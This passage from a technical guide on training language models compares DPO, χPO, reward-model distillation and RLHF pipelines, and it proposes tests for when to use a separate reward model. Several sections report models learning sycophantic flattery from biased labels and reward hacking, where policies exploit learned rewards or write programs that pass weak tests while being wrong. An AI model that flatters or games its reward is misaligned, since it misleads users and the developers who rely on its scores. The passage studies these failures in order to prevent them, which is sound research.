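Because the KL-penalised optimum depends exponentially on the reward, a moderate overestimate can make a rare response common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO scores a response by β log $z$, with $z$ the ratio of policy to reference probability, χPO uses

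$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

For large ratios, the first term dominates. The optimal ratio then grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

In the example with A, B and C, adding this penalty at β = 0.25 reduces C's probability from 58% to 5% and raises B's from 41% to 81%. The calculated mean true reward rises from −0.16 to 0.76, whereas the best achievable with a KL penalty alone, at any strength, was 0.61. The chi-squared penalty still allows B's probability to double, but it stops C from becoming thousands of times more probable relative to A.

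The protection still depends on β. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy with both penalties produces C 94% of the time. Neither penalty offers much protection when the harmful response is already common.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO needs the dataset to cover only the good policy it is compared with, whereas guarantees for DPO need global coverage. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a network that can represent the target policy. It therefore addresses poor coverage but doesn't settle whether χPO avoids the failures that Gopalan and colleagues describe.

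When applied to whole responses, the extra term severely limits how far the policy can move. In the question about South Africa's president, with β = 0.1, DPO reached an implicit reward of 0.5 for the Ramaphosa answer by making it 148 times more probable, while χPO reaches the same reward when the answer becomes 3.7 times more probable. This keeps the policy close to the reference, but it may also prevent useful changes, especially in long responses, where small changes to each token's probability multiply into a large ratio.

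### Distilling a reward model

Offline training can also use a reward model without generating responses. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the differences between the model's scores:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2\Big]$$

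Here $h$ is the gap between the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 points above the Zuma answer and β is 0.1, training stops widening the gap at 15. Like DP3O, distillation therefore gives every pair a finite target gap.

Distillation still passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also train against a family of reward models, chosen so that at least one is likely to approximate people's preferences reasonably well. They report that this makes the policy more robust to shifts in the distribution of preference labels. Like the ensembles used with PPO, this method offers little protection when every model in the family has learned the same bias.

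Distillation on the original pairs doesn't fix the problem of a limited policy either. In the example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a perfect reward model gives the right score differences, but if nearly all the pairs compare the first and third responses, the best fit is still θ = 1. A team could get a better fit without new human labels by having the reward model score other pairs and training on those as well. With all three pairs equally common, the best fit is θ = −0.5, and the mean reward rises to 2.20 instead of falling to 1.85. The improvement comes from changing which comparisons the policy has to match, so it depends on whether the reward model scores the added pairs correctly.

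### Biased labels harm both methods

None of these remedies can correct for raters who preferred the wrong thing. The proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF perform equally well when their networks can express the same rewards requires only that both methods fit the same labels, not that the labels reflect the true reward. If the labels favour flattery, both methods learn the same reward for it and produce the same flattering policy.

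Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one 70% of the time, even though the plain one is better. Both methods learn a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of flattery. If the reference policy flatters 30% of the time, the optimal policy flatters 70% of the time at β = 0.5 and 93% of the time at β = 0.25.

In practice, PPO and DPO can amplify the bias to different degrees. PPO samples new responses and can find flattering phrases that no rater saw, while DPO has to generalise from the phrases in the dataset. But neither method has information that would correct the raters. Filtering or reweighting the pairs can help both.

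### Does RLHF absorb corrupted labels better?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims that two-stage RLHF has an advantage over DPO on corrupted labels, but its proof doesn't support the claim. The thesis states that when a fraction γ of the preference signal is wrong, DPO's shortfall is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ², which would be a large difference at small γ.

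The argument for DPO supposes that raters follow their true preferences with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise choose at random. If $\Delta$ is the true reward gap between two responses, the share of raters who choose the better one is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

DPO fits this corrupted share, so the gap it learns is too small. When the true gap is 1.5, DPO learns a gap of 1.30 at γ = 0.1 and 1.12 at γ = 0.2. The error is roughly proportional to γ, as Guo says.

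Reward model training selects the reward that best fits the labels, even if the network can represent a more accurate one. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels also learns gaps of 1.30 and 1.12, and a larger network would learn the same error because it would reproduce the corrupted shares more exactly. For RLHF, Guo assumes that a sufficiently large reward model can represent a reward whose error is proportional to γ², and concludes that training will find it, but this doesn't follow from the assumption.

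If γ were known, a method could remove the error by including the random choices in its model of the raters, as Christiano and colleagues did. The same correction works in DPO's loss, so it gives neither method an advantage.

The claimed rate for DPO is also wrong if the KL-penalised objective measures the shortfall. Near that objective's optimum, a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error, and both methods would have this loss. With two equally probable responses and β = 1, the loss is 0.003 at γ = 0.1 and 0.012 at γ = 0.2, about four times as much.

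Guo also reports experiments with 500 items in which RLHF did better than DPO as γ rose. At γ = 0.2, the mean reward with the largest reward model was 0.841 for RLHF and 0.734 for DPO. With the smallest, it was 0.749 for RLHF and 0.728 for DPO. These results are evidence of a difference in that setup, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

In tests on language models, methods that use a reward model do not consistently outperform training directly on the preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that iterative DPO, which relies on a learned reward model, still outperformed offline DPO with 30% of the labels flipped but did much worse with 45% flipped.

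## When is the full pipeline worth running?

Fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it is worthwhile when the reward model ranks new responses better than the DPO policy does and people agree with its rankings. A team can test both conditions before running PPO. Published recipes are less useful than these tests because many developers now have sources of reward that a fixed preference dataset doesn't provide, particularly programs that check answers automatically.

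### What developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 (2024) with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same order for the institute's later model. DPO improved that model, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses made it worse, and running DPO before reinforcement learning worked best overall.

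Humans did not choose the preferred responses in much of Olmo 3's preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs contain one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and the larger model's response was treated as the better one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before, and RLVR did not reverse the increase.

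Other developers also use reinforcement learning for open-ended answers, with rewards from a learned judge. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rules and compilers for mathematics and code, and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) adds a third source of reward, a language model that compares each response with a reference answer. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also combines rules with a language-model judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, lists the technical report for the newer Qwen3.5 as forthcoming, but Qwen's model card mentions reinforcement learning across a very large number of agent environments.

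Some recent pipelines use generative reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces reward models that output a single score with one that reasons about a response in text and grades it against a rubric. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. The report says this gives robust scores with few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no comparison with an ordinary reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, trains a generative judge partly on human preferences, citing evidence that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models.

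| Model | Training after the base model | Source of reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR | automatic checks |
| Qwen3, general stage | reinforcement learning | rules, comparison with reference answers, and a reward model fitted to human preferences |
| DeepSeek-V4 | fine-tuning and GRPO for separate specialists, then distillation into one model | rules, tests and a generative judge |
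| Nemotron 3 Nano | GRPO | automatic checks, and a generative judge for RLHF |

Developers differ on when to use a learned reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) runs RLVR, then training on software tasks, then RLHF, while *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) puts RLHF before reinforcement learning on agent tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from Meta, lists reward models, automatic checks and task success as rewards for one stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages.

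When these reports name an algorithm, it is usually GRPO. *Limite 1B* (2026) is an exception. It describes a short DPO run followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning, the last of which uses a value network, which GRPO omits.

### A reward model with no new human labels

The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to training on a static dataset. The Amazon team trained a 106-billion-parameter model without commissioning any human labels. They ran the stages that used automatic checks early and RLHF last, because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily and a short final stage gives it less time to do so.

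In that last stage, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the policy's responses to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and GRPO updated the policy. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, as judged by a language model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses, but they report no DPO run for comparison. They also did not train on HH-RLHF's own labels, so the reward model added information from outside the dataset. This gave reinforcement learning an advantage that a team with only its own pairs would not have.

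Training runs on prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied preference dataset, failed. The prompts were too hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team also excluded instruction-following and agent prompts from this stage, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints.

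### When a program can check the answer

Sampling adds no information about preferences if every score comes from the original labels. Running a program's tests, by contrast, may reveal something that no preference pair contained. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with such a check. New human comparisons also add information, but far more slowly.

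The amount of new information can be large. For software tasks, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* describes training steps with 64 prompts and 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts per step. Fifty-nine such steps produce 60,416 verdicts on the policy's own recent work, more than the number of labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs.

GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the verdicts provide no training signal when all the attempts fail or all succeed. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped problems that their policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved.

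*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* favors using rules to compute rewards wherever possible because they resist manipulation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* claims that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking. Whether they do depends on how much the rules check. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model for programs that passed two simple tests did little to make the programs correct.

Reinforcement learning with good checks can still improve a strong model. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The run had no KL penalty and no supervised stage of its own.

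### OffSeeker: a research agent trained offline

Research agents search the web over many steps, and developers often train them with online reinforcement learning. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent without it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded research attempts by proprietary models, then used DPO on about 21,000 preference pairs.

The pairs came from the fine-tuned agent's own attempts. A language model scored several attempts at each task, and the researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. They kept a pair only if the preferred attempt had a higher score. The data therefore covered the agent's behaviour much better than a typical downloaded dataset would, although no person compared the attempts.

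The table shows scores on the Chinese and English versions of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, before and after each agent's last training stage.

| Agent | Last stage | Chinese version (%) | English version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | DPO | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
| DeepDive, 9B | reinforcement learning | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | reinforcement learning | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

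OffSeeker slightly beat the older WebSailor-32B, which scored 25.5% on the Chinese version after online training. It also beat WebExplorer-8B, another agent trained with reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. These results show that offline training can produce a competitive small agent, though reinforcement learning might still improve it. WebSailor-v2 gained almost 16 points from that stage. DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points on each of OffSeeker's six benchmarks, so most of OffSeeker's ability came from the base model and the recorded attempts.

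Search fees were only part of the cost of Zhou and colleagues' GRPO run. The searches cost about $350 for 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, for a total of 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, the computing would cost at least three times as much as the searches. Collecting the offline data also required live web searches, although another team can now reuse the data without paying for them again.

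In a fuller comparison of computing time, *Glasseek* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter search agent used about 240 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. Offline preference training can also fail to help. In *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), a shopping agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after training with KTO.

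### Does a separate reward model judge better?

A team that has trained a DPO policy can test, with little compute, whether a separate reward model would judge responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. The team sets aside about 2,000 pairs whose prompts appear nowhere in training and fits a reward model to the remaining pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy. It then counts how often each of the two agrees with the raters on the held-out pairs.

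Swamy and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate, and their explanation for the gains from online training depends on that advantage. If the two are equally accurate, there is less reason to expect reinforcement learning to help.

The difference in accuracy needs a significance test. Suppose the two scorers disagree on 300 of the 2,000 pairs, and the raters agree with the reward model on 170 of those and with the other scorer on 130. The reward model is then 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is fairly good evidence of a small but real difference.

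A badly tuned DPO run can make this difference look larger than it is. The test also treats the raters' labels as correct, so a scorer that learns their biases will get higher accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is shorter will reveal a scorer that depends mainly on length.

Even an unbiased test covers only the kinds of response in the dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with almost the same held-out accuracy often gave their highest scores to different new responses. The next test therefore uses responses from the policy.

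### Do people like what the reward model picks?

For each of 300 new prompts, the team samples 16 responses from the DPO policy and selects the one the reward model scores highest. People then compare it with a random response from the same 16, without knowing which is which. Their judgments aren't used for training, so the preference dataset stays fixed. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points, so a win rate of 60% would be clear evidence that the reward model can find better responses.

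Two earlier findings motivate this test. Swamy and colleagues found that more accurate scorers chose better summaries in best-of-N sampling, and Gao and colleagues found that choosing from too many samples can lower quality. Repeating the test with 4, 64 and 256 samples shows whether people's approval keeps rising. If approval falls while the reward model's score rises, the team has found overoptimisation before running PPO.

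The result can overstate how much PPO would gain, because Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model may help best-of-16 sampling far more than it helps PPO. It can also fail to reveal harm that appears later in PPO training. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence from the DPO policy is only 1.8 for best-of-16 and 4.5 for best-of-256. PPO may move much further from that policy and reach responses that neither test sampled.

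Using a language model instead of human judges would save money but could miss the fault the test is meant to find. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trained a policy against a reward model that favoured length. Language-model judges could give the long answers higher scores, while human raters often disliked them and ranked that policy second to last. The human evaluation was small, with four of the paper's authors rating 150 examples. People make mistakes too, so human judges need enough time and a way to verify claims when they rate factual or technical answers.

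### How far has the policy moved from the data?

This distance is worth measuring because, by Song and colleagues' theorem, DPO's guarantee depends on coverage of the responses the policy might produce. A team can sample a few thousand responses from the DPO policy and average their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy. It can also train a small classifier to tell the policy's responses from the dataset's responses to the same prompts. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets.

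A classifier may identify the policy's responses only because they contain more bullet points, so its success is weak evidence about whether the reward model can judge them. Conversely, the KL divergence can be small even when the policy's behavior has changed substantially. For example, raising the share of flattering responses from 30% to 60% can produce a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats.

Comparing several reward models trained with different random seeds gives a more direct warning. If their scores disagree much more on the policy's responses than on the dataset's, the labels probably don't determine how the policy's responses are scored. Agreement is less informative, since all the models may have learned the same bias.

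The case for both methods is weaker when the policy's current responses are far from those in the dataset. DPO probably has little control over such responses, which is a reason to train on fresh samples, but the reward model's scores for them are also less reliable. The human comparisons of best-of-N winners help show which problem matters more. If people still prefer the winners, the reward model is accurate at least some way beyond the dataset.

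### 60,000 pairs about chat style

Suppose a team has an 8-billion-parameter chat model and 60,000 pairs of replies, with labels showing which style people preferred. No program can check whether people will like a reply, so all the evidence about style comes from the labels. DPO is the sensible first run because it takes little compute, so the team can try several settings.

The team should check response length first. Chang and colleagues examined 53,502 usable pairs from a public dataset of chatbot votes and found that preferred responses averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. On such data, a reward model could score well in the first test largely by rewarding longer responses. In HH-RLHF the averages were 79 and 73 tokens, so the risk varies greatly between datasets.

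If the reward model beats DPO's implicit reward by less than a point and people choose its best-of-16 winners only 51% of the time, the team should keep the DPO policy. Cleaning the preference pairs is likely to help more than PPO would. If the reward model beats the implicit reward by 4 points, including on pairs where the shorter reply won, and people choose its winners 60% of the time, training on fresh samples is worth trying.

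Iterative DPO or GRPO is the better choice for that trial, since recent comparisons give no particular reason to train PPO's value network. The team can run the same tests on a public reward model, since Rufus-Air improved its chat scores with one. The team should keep the prompts close to those on which the reward model passed, and rerun its mathematics and coding benchmarks after training.

### 60,000 pairs about multi-step code

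Suppose each pair compares two attempts by a coding agent to fix a bug in a large program. An attempt may include dozens of searches, edits and commands, and the label doesn't record which of these made one attempt better than the other. The team first needs to know whether it can still run the code.

If the tasks come with working environments and good tests, the tests replace the preference data as the main source of reward. The team can use the preference pairs for a short DPO stage, as Olmo 3 does before RLVR, and then run reinforcement learning against the tests. The first two checks on the reward model become less important. The team should instead look for wrong programs that pass the tests, and count how many tasks the policy solves sometimes but not always.

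Gains on multi-step work may be modest. In Chang and colleagues' recipe, reinforcement learning on competitive programming raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 68.6% to 75.9%. The later stage for coding agents raised the share of real software issues solved on SWE-bench Verified only from 65.6% to 67.8%. After two more stages on other tasks, the finished model again solved 65.6%.

The case for PPO is stronger here than in chat because its value network can assign credit to individual steps in a long attempt. *Limite 1B* uses a value network for its last run, in which attempts can be up to 131,000 tokens long. One recipe is weak evidence that the network was necessary, so a team should try GRPO first and add a value network if long attempts fail to improve.

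If the team can't run the code, the full pipeline is hard to justify. Its reward model would have to score long attempts without execution results, and Chang and colleagues found their reward model too unreliable for agent prompts. Wen and colleagues found that human judges are also weak, even on much shorter programs. The team would do better to rebuild environments and write tests for a few hundred of the tasks. It can then check whether the reward model's best-of-16 winners pass more tests than random attempts do. If they don't, the reward model would give PPO no useful signal.
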